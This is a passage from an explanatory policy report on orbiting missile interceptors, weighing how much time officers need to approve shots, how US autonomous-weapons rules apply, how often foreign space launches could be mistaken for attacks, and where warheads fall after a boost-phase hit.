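An officer's possible contribution in that time depends on what the officer knows that the software does not. The computers also detect a stage burning out during the wait, probably sooner than the officer does. The officer's advantage is knowledge of events outside the track, such as a diplomatic crisis, an exercise or an announced launch, and most of this is available before the missile leaves the ground. Thirty seconds might therefore be enough to compare a launch with what the officer already expects that day. Ten seconds would probably allow little more than noticing the alarm and pressing a button. The Department of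 Defense policy *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify a minimum time for that judgment.

Hawley advises teaching crews that the system makes mistakes and training them on hard cases until they know when to doubt it. But he writes that operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, and that such attacks clearly need a high level of automation.

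### The alert-level problem

If small attacks leave time for a person to decide and large ones don't, an obvious compromise is to increase automation as the threat grows. General Guetlein has described a system that keeps people in the loop in peacetime and automates more as a threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but object that Guetlein hasn't said who would decide to change the level of automation.

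Somebody has to judge whether the threat has grown, and the signs are usually ambiguous. Gopalaswamy and Dant point to December 2023, when drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Personnel there detected the drones but could not tell their purpose and had no authority to act. An official who can move the slider also has reason to hesitate, because the other side may read the move as preparation for war.

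They also ask what happens when an adversary learns what moves the slider. It could keep its preparations below the threshold, or it could raise tension until the satellites switch to automatic fire, then launch cheap boosters without warheads to draw off the interceptors. Keeping the threshold secret might help for a while, but Eisenhower's secret came out through the general who held the authority.

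A surprise attack in peacetime would come while the defence was on its slowest setting, which requires approval before firing. If the United States had bought only enough interceptors for automatic fire against a Hwasong-18, that wait would leave gaps in the coverage. The first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to deter a decapitation strike, so the gaps would weaken the defence against one of the attacks it is meant to prevent. Buying enough interceptors to allow a 30-second wait would close the gaps, but the defence could then wait for approval against that missile at any alert level, so changing the setting with the alert level would help much less.

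Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules in advance and rehearsing them. They cite Israel's Home Front Command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without anyone approving it, because officials have already set the rules and practised them against thousands of real launches. The comparison is more useful for speed than for risk, since a mistaken siren sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, while a mistaken interceptor destroys another country's rocket. The United States also can't rehearse against thousands of real ICBM launches.

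*Machines Under Command*, an opinion article in The American Mind, proposes applying the weapons control statuses that air-defence units already use to autonomous weapons. Under "weapons free", a unit may fire at anything it has not recognised as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has recognised as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander would set the status and be responsible for the consequences, but a surprise attack could still come while the status was "weapons hold".

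Standing permission by region lets software fire at large rockets from a given country at any time. Nobody has to notice a crisis first, and there is no crisis threshold for an adversary to study. However, a false alarm on a quiet day could also lead the software to launch an interceptor without human approval. Requiring approval while the interceptor is in flight would reduce the risk of a mistaken intercept, provided the communications link works.

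If a scheme has more than one setting, its operators also need practice in switching between them. In 2003, an officer gave a fatal order to change the setting of Patriot launchers, not realising that it would fire a missile.

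## US autonomous weapons policy and missile interceptors in orbit

Since 2012, the Pentagon has had rules for weapons that can fire without human approval. The latest published version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers design, testing, fielding and use. It excludes mines, cyber weapons and unarmed craft, among other things, but not missile defence, and its definitions mention platforms in space. It sets conditions that weapons must meet and names the officials who must approve them. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

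### Whether an interceptor in orbit is an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so a constellation that fires by itself is autonomous even if an officer is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its computers may still find the target, decide when to fire and steer the weapon to impact.

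The category therefore depends on who selects the missile. If an officer approves a shot at one missile and software does everything else, the interceptor is semi-autonomous. If software has standing permission to shoot at any large rocket rising from North Korea, the interceptor is autonomous, even if the permission covers only a small region or a short period. An operator can select a group of targets in advance, but the group must be discrete, such as a particular flight of aircraft. Under the directive, a general class or even a particular model of tank does not count as a discrete group, so "large rockets from North Korea" does not qualify.

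The response to a salvo is harder to classify. Ten missiles leaving one silo field within a minute resemble a flight of aircraft, so an officer might approve firing at all of them with one decision and keep the weapon semi-autonomous. But it is difficult to argue that the officer selected missiles that were still in their silos when the decision was made.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approvals as one that is always autonomous. General Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose any degree of automation, so his interceptors would fall under the stricter rules even if crews always kept them on manual approval.

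The definition of an autonomous weapon applies whether or not the target has people on board, but the lack of a crew on an ICBM weakens the main argument against such weapons. Campaigners argue mainly that software would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, which is hardly a problem with a missile in flight. Civilians could still be harmed if the software mistook a crewed space launch for an ICBM, or if a damaged missile dropped its warhead on a third country. Officials reviewing a design must verify that it "accounts for risks to non-targets", which would include both dangers.

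### Appropriate levels of human judgement

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

Before formal development, reviewers look for this judgement in the weapon's "envisioned planning and employment processes". A supporter of automatic fire can therefore argue that a president who sets the firing conditions months ahead, with intelligence and legal advice, exercises more judgement than an officer with ten seconds at a console. The wording is also consistent with the objection that a president deciding so early knows nothing about the circumstances of the actual launch.

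The directive also requires an engagement to stay within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do this must break off or get operator input before continuing, and an interceptor that has lost its radio link can only break off because it cannot receive that input. Satellites might still be allowed to fire on their last orders after losing contact, provided the orders contain a time limit and a region that each satellite can check for itself.

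The directive lists jamming, decoys and lost communications among the causes of failure, so a defence that wastes its interceptors on empty boosters has failed under its definition. It calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, a large omission for a weapon that might destroy another country's space launch.

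### Local defence of a continent

An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials unless it is exempt. The exemption most relevant to missile defence covers operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It applies to the defence of staffed installations and crewed platforms such as ships. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes that seem to fit this description.

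| Condition for the exemption | Argument that a constellation meets it | Argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | An officer can call off the kill vehicle for most of its flight | The officer loses this power when the link fails |
| The target is equipment | An ICBM carries nobody | Software may be unable to tell it from a crewed space launch |
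| The attack is time-critical or meant to saturate the defence | The boost phase lasts a few minutes, and an attacker has reason to fire a salvo | None of any weight |
| The defence is local | The directive allows networked defence, with the weapon away from the site it protects | The interceptor hits the missile thousands of kilometres from the American mainland |
| The weapon defends an installation with personnel | Bases, command posts and silo fields are likely targets | When the interceptor fires, nobody knows whether the missile is heading for a base or a city |

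The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. The word "local" must exclude something, and the defence of a whole continent is a clear example. A lawyer arguing for the exemption could point to the directive's flow chart, which omits the word and whose only test is whether a supervised weapon defends platforms or installations against such attacks. But the chart is meant to help readers apply the policy, and the policy itself contains the word.

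Guetlein's first aim, deterring a strike on the country's leaders, makes the exemption look more plausible because it means protecting a few command posts, but the target would still be unknown.

A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. If a satellite counts as a vehicle, the interceptors might be allowed to shoot automatically at a missile sent to destroy them, without the senior approvals required for shooting at an ICBM.

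The exemption matters less than the argument over "local" suggests, because an exempt weapon still has to allow human judgement, pass the same kinds of test and undergo a legal review. It skips two rounds of senior approval, but those take place years before any launch, so they don't reduce the time the interceptor has to fly. Programme managers who claim an exemption have to document it before formal development and again before fielding.

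### Review and testing

Three officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon must be approved again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

It is unclear when the first round of approval would fall for Golden Dome. Formal development starts at Milestone B in a major programme, and after a preliminary design review near the end of the technology development phase in others. The prize contest, with its four gates, doesn't fit either pattern neatly. The second round is easier to place because it comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use, even through a prototyping effort, but does not include tests and experiments. A demonstration in 2028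 would not need the second approval, but keeping the same satellites armed and on alert afterwards would.

Testers have to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" and withstands cyberattack, and they have to look for unexpected behaviour. For an SBI, an adaptive adversary would presumably use salvos, mid-flight turns and cheap decoy boosters. Displays must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself, a distinction that a Patriot officer misunderstood in 2003.

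A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Extending a defence against North Korea to cover Russian silos would probably require one. A new North Korean missile might too, and the country can develop one quickly. The Pentagon could then have to choose between a slow update and deciding that the change is not substantial enough to need a review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the central rule on human judgement or the testing requirements.

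Outsiders may never learn which route the Pentagon takes. The Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not discuss the process for any particular weapon.

### The January 2026 memo

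In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force. The campaign group Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgement.

The memo, published by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, does not support that claim. Neither the directive nor the phrase "human judgment" appears in it, though its classified annex could contain more. Officials and analysts still treated the directive as current policy in May and June, which would make little sense if its central rule had been removed in January.

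The campaigners still had grounds for worry. The memo orders officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its goals, and it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Because the directive is not a law, the board could apparently waive parts of it, although the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive the senior review. The memo assigns the board to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who is also one of the three officials whose approval an SBI would need before formal development.

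### The order to revise the directive

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uncrewed systems and drones and whose budget request had risen from $225 million to $55 billion. Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and, although Ernst had asked about drones, brought up Golden Dome, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He described an interceptor in orbit that he hoped could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. He said policy should allow for different levels of risk and would change more often than it used to.

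Hitting a missile 90 seconds after launch leaves almost no time for an officer to approve the shot. If the firing solution comes at 45 seconds, as the American Physical Society assumes for solid-propellant missiles, the interceptor has 45 seconds to fly and can reach about 100 kilometres. Covering the same area would then take about 16 times as many interceptors as it would if the hit came at 165 seconds. If an officer took 12 seconds to approve the shot, the reach would fall to little more than 50 kilometres.

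On 5 June Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The new version has to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Applying this requirement to SBIs would first mean deciding which command they belong to.

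The deadline was 3 September. No replacement seems to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is probably still in force, though the Pentagon could have finished a revision without announcing it.

Outside experts disagree about how much needs to change. One position, reflected in the title of Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, is that an update is enough. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. Reviewers would then examine both the satellites and the software that combines tracks and assigns interceptors. That approach suits Golden Dome, because most of the choosing would happen in the network.

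### Proposals in Congress

Because the directive is only Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy act would put the existing review process and the phrase about human judgement into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee also tries to define the phrase in the draft. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and end an engagement. They would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and keep records of how they selected targets.

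A supervised SBI with a working abort link could probably meet those terms. Satellites that fire after losing contact would have trouble meeting them, since nobody could supervise them or intervene. The records would be useful after a mistaken shot, when the United States might have to explain quickly why it had destroyed another country's rocket. If the law also adopted the directive's exemptions, the meaning of "local defense" would become a legal question, and the Pentagon could no longer settle it by rewriting its own policy.

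The House version only tells the Pentagon to update the directive and defers more to its judgement. Negotiators had not finished the act in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If the Senate's language is dropped, it may return next year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that most of that language comes from, is in line to chair the committee once Democrats take over in January.

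### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate a delay would be exempt.

The five-second figure comes partly from research on how quickly drivers of automated cars work out what is happening around them. ARI reports that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture and gain little after about seven. These results may transfer poorly to an officer who must judge whether a foreign government has just started a nuclear war. ARI also cites the 2003 Tornado shooting, in which it says the operator had less than ten seconds. British investigators found that the crew that fired had about a minute, and if they were right, a five-second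 rule would have changed nothing. ARI accepts that operators also need training and well-designed displays.

SBIs would almost certainly not be subject to the rule, because they are defensive and time-critical, and a shot at an unmanned missile might not count as lethal. Yet the delay would be tolerable in the cases that physicists usually study. By the reach formula, a five-second delay would add about 5 per cent to the number of interceptors needed against a liquid-propellant Hwasong-15 and 11 per cent against a solid-propellant Hwasong-18. For a hit at 90 seconds, as Michael described, it would add more than half. A blanket exemption would cover all three cases, including slow-burning missiles against which a person could have much longer than five seconds to decide.

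ARI's other proposal might affect SBIs more. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would have to certify any AI system in a weapon, with a document listing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. ARI proposes no exemption from this requirement for defensive systems. ARI is most concerned about machine learning, whose errors are harder to predict than those of the fixed rules in Aegis and Patriot. Software trained to recognise missiles from their first seconds of flight would have few examples to learn from, since North Korea flew the Hwasong-18 only three times in 2023.

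## Space launches, missile tests and accidental launches mistaken for attacks

Nearly every large rocket that a boost-phase defence detects will be carrying a satellite or a dummy warhead. There were 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025, and no country has ever fired a nuclear-armed ICBM at another. Software with standing permission to fire would have to hold fire on more than a hundred harmless foreign rockets every year, deciding on each within about a minute of launch.

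### What a satellite can tell in the first minute

The first firing solution, 45 to 65 seconds after launch, gives an aim point but doesn't settle whether to shoot. In the National Academies' account, the defense judges whether a launch is a hostile missile at the very start of an engagement, before estimating its path. The American Physical Society leaves that judgment to the decision time, and its smallest constellations allow no decision time.

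| Clue | When the defence has it | What it helps to separate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch site | First sighting, 30 to 45 s | A satellite pad from a silo field | Some satellites leave from ships, and some missiles from spaceports |
| Brightness and rate of climb | 45 to 65 s | ICBMs from very large or very small rockets | Some satellite launchers are converted ICBMs |
| Heading | Roughly at 45 to 65 s, better after 100 s | A flight towards the United States from one going elsewhere | A missile can turn |
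| End of the first stage | 65 s for the Hwasong-18, 128 s for the Hwasong-15 | Known types of missile | A converted missile has the same stages |
| Final speed | After 3 to 5 minutes | A satellite launcher from an ICBM | The deadline for a hit has passed |

Flame brightness can distinguish an ICBM from a much larger or smaller rocket. China's Long March 5 lifts off with more than twice the thrust of the heaviest ICBM, so its flame should be recognizably brighter. But some space launchers use missile engines, so their flames look like those of missiles. China's Long March 2 family was developed from the DF-5 ICBM, and Russia's START-1 is a converted Topol ICBM.

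A rocket's heading is more useful for telling a satellite launch from an attack. North Korea launches its satellites south over the Yellow Sea, while its missiles would fly north or north-east to reach the United States. Most Chinese satellites also head south or east, away from the Arctic route to American cities. Russian launches are harder to distinguish, because some satellites from the Plesetsk spaceport go north. An attacker could also exploit a defence that ignored every southbound rocket by launching a missile south and turning it later, though a 90-degree turn would reduce its range far more than the 20-degree turns that physicists have modelled.

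The clearest difference between a satellite launch and an ICBM launch appears too late for boost-phase interception. A satellite launcher has to reach nearly 8 kilometres a second, compared with about 7 for an ICBM, and usually burns for eight minutes or more, but the two can look much the same until the point at which an ICBM would burn out.

A missile test is even harder to tell from an attack because it uses the same missile. Russia usually fires its test ICBMs east from Plesetsk to Kamchatka, and North Korea fires its test ICBMs almost straight up so that they land in the Sea of Japan. Those paths are recognizable after a minute or two, but at 45 seconds a Hwasong-18 is climbing steeply whether it is on a test flight or bound for Los Angeles.

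Failed launches can also confuse a defence that fires very early. *Nuclear Tracker* (2025), from the Indian think tank CAPSS, describes a Russian Sarmat test in autumn 2025 that failed about seven seconds into flight, when the missile began to tumble and then caught fire. From orbit, that would have looked like a sudden bright spot at a missile base. A defence that waited for the spot to gain horizontal speed would have ignored it, but one that fired after 15 seconds would have had little evidence except the location, which suggested a launch.

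### Wrong shots in a year of launches

The expected number of wrong shots in a year is the number of harmless rockets multiplied by the share of them that the software mistakes for attacks. The number of harmless rockets is fairly well known. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell's public record, Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*, lists 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, 181 of them by the United States. Payload's *2025 Orbital Launch Attempts by Country* uses the same data and lists 92 attempts by China, eight by European companies and 17 by the American company Rocket Lab from New Zealand. Russian companies made 17, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches*. The remaining 14 were mostly by India and Japan. Other counts differ slightly. AIAA's *SpaceX and China Power Record-Breaking Year for Orbital Launches* (2026) repeats a total of 324, which leaves out five Starship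 test flights.

Missile tests are much harder to count because nobody publishes a full list. At least four foreign long-range missiles flew in 2025. Russia launched a Yars and a submarine-based Sineva on 22 October, and separately the Sarmat that failed. India tested its Agni-5, which has a range of over 5,000 kilometres according to The EurAsian Times. The true number is probably higher. The Pentagon estimated that China alone launched about 135 ballistic missiles for tests and training in 2021, most of them probably of shorter range.

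The table applies four assumed error rates to these counts. It treats American launches as known to the defence. North Korea had no known satellite launch or ICBM test in 2025, so its column uses 2023, when it tested five ICBMs and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korean Missile Test Activity* (2023), tried three times to put a satellite in orbit.

| Share of harmless rockets mistaken for attacks | Everywhere outside the United States (152 rockets) | China, Russia and North Korea (112) | The same three, minus known spaceports (3) | North Korea only, in 2023 (8) |
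|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 152 | 112 | 3 | 8 |
| 10% | 15 | 11 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

The top row shows what would happen if nobody cleared any rockets and the defence fired at every one. The American Physical Society's 2003 study suggested that the defence might have to fire at every uncleared rocket.

At an error rate of 1 per cent, automatic fire over China, Russia and North Korea would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one wrong shot each year. At 0.1 per cent, it would have the same chance over ten years. Excluding launches from known spaceports cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 40. The three rockets left are the Sineva, the Sarmat and a Chinese satellite launcher that took off from a platform in the Yellow Sea in October 2025. The Yars is excluded because it flew from Plesetsk, one of the known spaceports.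 Other Chinese launches at sea would add a few more.

Most alarms would be false even with good software, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that one attacking missile is launched every hundred years and that the software never misses it. With 112 harmless rockets a year, the software would have to mistake fewer than one in 11,000 of them for an attack before an alarm was more likely to be real than false. Engineers using only foreign launches would need about 300 years of results without a mistake to show that the software was that accurate.

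Errors would also cluster by rocket type, because software that misidentifies one new rocket will probably misidentify the next one of the same type. Three Chinese rocket types made their first flights in 2025. Some harmless rockets carry people. Of the eight crewed flights to orbit that year, two left from China and two from Kazakhstan on Russian rockets.

The table counts only rockets, but satellites also detect jets and fires, which are far more common. If the defence had to assess one harmless but suspicious hot spot an hour and mistook 0.1 per cent of them for missiles, it would have nearly nine false alarms a year.

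### Sunlight over Montana, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites indicated that an American ICBM had taken off from a missile field in Montana. Within minutes, they indicated four more launches. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He could not be certain until some minutes later, when ground radars that would have detected real missiles found nothing. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an unlucky angle.

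The infrared sensors in a boost-phase defence could make the same kind of mistake. A defence that fired after 15 seconds might well have shot at the reflection. One that waited 45 seconds for a track would probably have rejected it, because a reflection barely moves. A second satellite viewing the area from a different angle would not have seen the same glare. Ignoring launches from spaceports would not have helped, because the false launches appeared to come from a real missile field.

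Petrov had minutes to think, and his best argument that the alarm was false was the small number of missiles. That argument would be weaker for a defence against North Korea, which might fire only one.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a multi-stage rocket climbing from the Norwegian Sea area on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he could use to authorise a nuclear strike. After several minutes, officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It landed near Svalbard 24 minutes after launch. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to a mistaken strike.

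An infrared satellite would probably have been better than the radar at telling the rocket from a Trident missile. The rocket weighed about five tonnes, roughly a tenth as much as a Trident, so its flame was far too faint to look like one. Its four motors also burned for only about a minute in total, with pauses in between. An interceptor that left 45 seconds after the launch would have had very little time to reach it.

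Limiting fire authority by launch site would have ruled out firing on the rocket from Andøya. But such limits are of no use against submarine-launched missiles, the threat the Russian officers feared, because these can come from almost any stretch of ocean.

### The Indian missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air force detected it at 18:43 local time and tracked it until it crashed near Mian Channu at 18:50, having flown over Pakistan for roughly half of that time. Pakistan did not shoot it down or fire back. India admitted the accident two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. It later dismissed three air force officers for failing to follow procedures.

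Analysts identified the missile as a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that uses a rocket for a few seconds and then flies through the atmosphere on a jet engine. A defence built for ICBMs would have detected a brief flash at most and had nothing to hit. The case matters more as evidence that a nuclear-armed state can accidentally fire a missile at another and say nothing until long after it lands.

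### Rockets launched to deceive

A government could also cause this confusion on purpose. Besides launching empty boosters to use up interceptors, it could try to provoke a shot by announcing a satellite launch and choosing a rocket and heading that resemble an attack. The United States would then either attack another country's property in peacetime or hold fire and reveal something about which launches its software ignores.

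A decoy has to pass as a missile only until the defence fires. If the defence fired automatically, a copy of the Hwasong-18's first stage would be enough. If it paused for 30 seconds first, it would see that no second stage had lit, so the decoy would need another motor. A copy of the Hwasong-15's first stage would still pass, because it would be burning when the pause ended.

Interceptors fired in error can also look like an attack. The 2003 study warned that China or Russia might mistake ground-launched interceptors heading towards Chinese airspace for offensive missiles. Interceptors leaving orbit above a silo field could cause the same alarm, and the government of that country would have no more time to interpret them than the United States had to decide to fire them.

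### An accidental ICBM launch

The strongest argument for automatic fire in peacetime is the possibility of an accidental launch of a real missile. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead over a large American city could kill a million people. The 1999 law that set up the current national missile defence was widely understood to cover an accidental or unauthorised launch of one or a few ICBMs by Russia or China. Such a launch would come without a crisis to put anyone on alert.

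Countries have kept ICBMs in service since 1959 without launching one at another country by accident. Given 67 years without such a launch, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on its probability at about 4.5 per cent a year. The true risk could be far lower.

Suppose the chance of an accidental launch is 1 per cent a year, and automatic fire always works. Over a century, the defence would on average stop one accidental missile, and at an error rate of 0.1 per cent it would also shoot at about 11 harmless rockets over China, Russia and North Korea. Whether this does more good than harm depends mostly on the chance that a wrong shot leads to war. If a nuclear war would be 100 times as deadly as one warhead, automatic fire does more harm than good once more than about one wrong shot in 1,100 leads to such a war. Nobody can estimate that chance with any confidence, and supporters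 and opponents of automatic fire could each choose plausible figures that suit them.

Without a boost-phase intercept, the United States would still have 20 minutes or more after burnout to ask the other government what had happened and to fire its ground-based interceptors at a single missile, though the missile might release decoys. India's two days of silence suggest that it could not count on a quick answer. The constellations that the American Physical Society modelled would miss most Russian launches, accidental or not.

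### Launch notices and excluded sites

Several agreements require governments to announce launches. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of every ICBM and submarine-launched missile test, including the launch and impact areas. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, had its own notification rules, but it expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement did not expire with it, and when Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. In November 2024, Russia warned the United States about 30 minutes before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

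More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement covering missile tests and space launches, but China, North Korea and Iran have not. China told the United States in advance about its ICBM test into the Pacific in September 2024, though the two countries had no standing agreement on giving notice. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share notices of space launches as well, and planned a joint centre to exchange warning data, but it never opened.

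A launch notice helps only if it reaches whoever controls the weapon. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the 1995 rocket weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. For orbiting interceptors, somebody would have to load each notice into the software and check it. China also publishes airspace closures before most of its space launches, to keep aircraft away from falling stages. The Pentagon could use these to rule out an attack in many cases without China's cooperation, although an attacker could publish a false notice.

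Excluding spaceports altogether has a similar but more limited weakness. Each spaceport has only a few pads, so an attacker could hide one or two missiles there but not a hundred. Failing to intercept them would matter little in a large attack, but it would be serious in a decapitation strike, where one missile might be enough.

### Higher thresholds and a few seconds of review

In peacetime, the software could hold fire unless it detected at least two suspicious rockets within three minutes. If the 112 harmless launches from China, Russia and North Korea came at random times, two of them would fall that close together about once in 14 years, before any other check. But tests are not randomly timed, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that North Korea often launches several missiles at once, though most are of short or medium range. The rule would also let through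 every accidental launch of a single missile, and an attacker who learned of it would know that a missile fired alone would not be intercepted.

Holding fire can also be fatal. Gopalaswamy and Dant cite the January 2024 drone attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, which came as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers.

Human review requires more interceptors but can catch mistakes that a list cannot. If we assume, perhaps generously, that an officer with 12 seconds would catch nine out of ten of the software's errors, an error rate of 1 per cent would lead to about one wrong shot in nine years over the three countries, instead of one a year.

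North Korea's satellite launch of November 2023 shows where such an officer might help. North Korea had told Japan that the launch window would open at midnight, but the rocket left more than an hour early. Software that cleared only rockets launched inside their announced window would have treated it as unannounced. An officer who knew a satellite launch was due that night and saw a rocket rise from the expected pad would have had good reason to hold fire.

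## Where the warhead and debris fall after a boost-phase intercept

Even a successful intercept can drop a nuclear warhead on a country that has no part in the war. When the interceptor hits the booster, the engine stops, but the warhead coasts on with the speed it had at that moment. Engineers call it shortfall when a live warhead lands short of its target.

### Why the warhead can survive the hit

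The collision is violent enough to wreck the booster. Barton and colleagues calculate that a 50-kilogram kill vehicle closing at 10 kilometres a second carries almost 60 times the energy that typically destroys a missile's structure. But usually only a few explosive bolts hold the warhead to the last stage, and engineers design the warhead to survive re-entry. Cases in which range safety officers blew up stray rockets suggest that even a large explosion of the booster may leave the warhead unharmed.

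Destroying the warhead itself would solve this problem, but it is a much smaller target than the booster. The kill vehicle can stop the booster if it hits within about 50 centimetres of its aim point, but it must hit within 10 to 20 centimetres to destroy the warhead. A cover over the missile's nose can make the warhead's position uncertain by a metre or more. Chemical or biological bomblets are even harder to destroy, because a shock travels poorly through a loosely packed load.

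The United States has tested wider kill vehicles. In 1984 the Homing Overlay Experiment carried a device that opened like an umbrella, and a later test vehicle called ERIS stretched plastic film over an inflatable frame. Both hit their targets with the body of the vehicle, so the tests did not show whether the attachments worked. Barton and colleagues estimate that film 0.67 millimetres thick could do severe damage at 10 kilometres a second. A disc of this film 2 metres across would weigh about 3 kilograms without its frame. They warn that any such device could make the interceptor significantly larger, because the kill vehicle has to carry the extra mass through every manoeuvre. The film would also have to stay in place while the kill vehicle swerved at up to 15 times gravity.

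### How the landing point moves

The 2003 study gives how far each of its model missiles would send a warhead if the engine stopped a few seconds early. The table uses the study's liquid-propellant model, which burns for 240 seconds. The landing points assume a launch from northern North Korea towards Washington along the shortest path over the globe, ignoring the Earth's rotation.

| Engine stops after | Warhead lands | Place on the path to Washington |
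|---|---|---|
| 220 s | 3,700 km from launch | Russia's Arctic coast |
| 225 s | 4,500 km | Arctic Ocean |
| 230 s | about 6,000 km | Arctic Ocean, just short of Canada's outer islands |
| 235 s | 7,700 km | Mainland northern Canada |
| 240 s (no intercept) | up to 12,000 km | Washington is within range |

The missile's path crosses China before Russia and leaves Chinese territory about 900 kilometres from the launch site. To land that close, a warhead must be travelling at less than 3 kilometres a second when the missile is hit. The model missile passes that speed about a minute or more before burnout, so only a very early hit would drop the warhead in China.

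Barton and colleagues estimate that the warhead's projected impact point leaves Russia at 220 seconds and reaches Canada at 233. A defender who wants the warhead to land in the sea therefore has 13 seconds to hit the missile. The window may be two or three seconds shorter, because the impact point crosses Canada's Arctic islands before it reaches the mainland.

The interval is shorter for a missile aimed at the American interior, which flies over eastern Siberia, the Bering Sea and Alaska. Barton and colleagues put it at 10 seconds or less. On a path to Dallas, the sea between Russia and Alaska is about 800 to 900 kilometres wide, and the missile's range grows by that much in four or five seconds, between about 223 and 227 seconds after launch. Missiles aimed at the West Coast are the easiest case, because their warheads would generally fall in the ocean.

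Solid-propellant missiles can leave a longer window for intercept, depending on how hard the last stage accelerates. One of the study's two solid-propellant models could already throw a warhead past Russia's Arctic coast 40 seconds before burnout but could not reach Canada until about 15 seconds before, which leaves a window of at least 25 seconds. For the other model, the window is about 16 seconds.

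### Too early and too late

These figures give the defender an earliest and a latest useful moment for the hit. Waiting for the earliest moment conflicts with firing quickly, and making the latest moment earlier leaves a person less time to decide.

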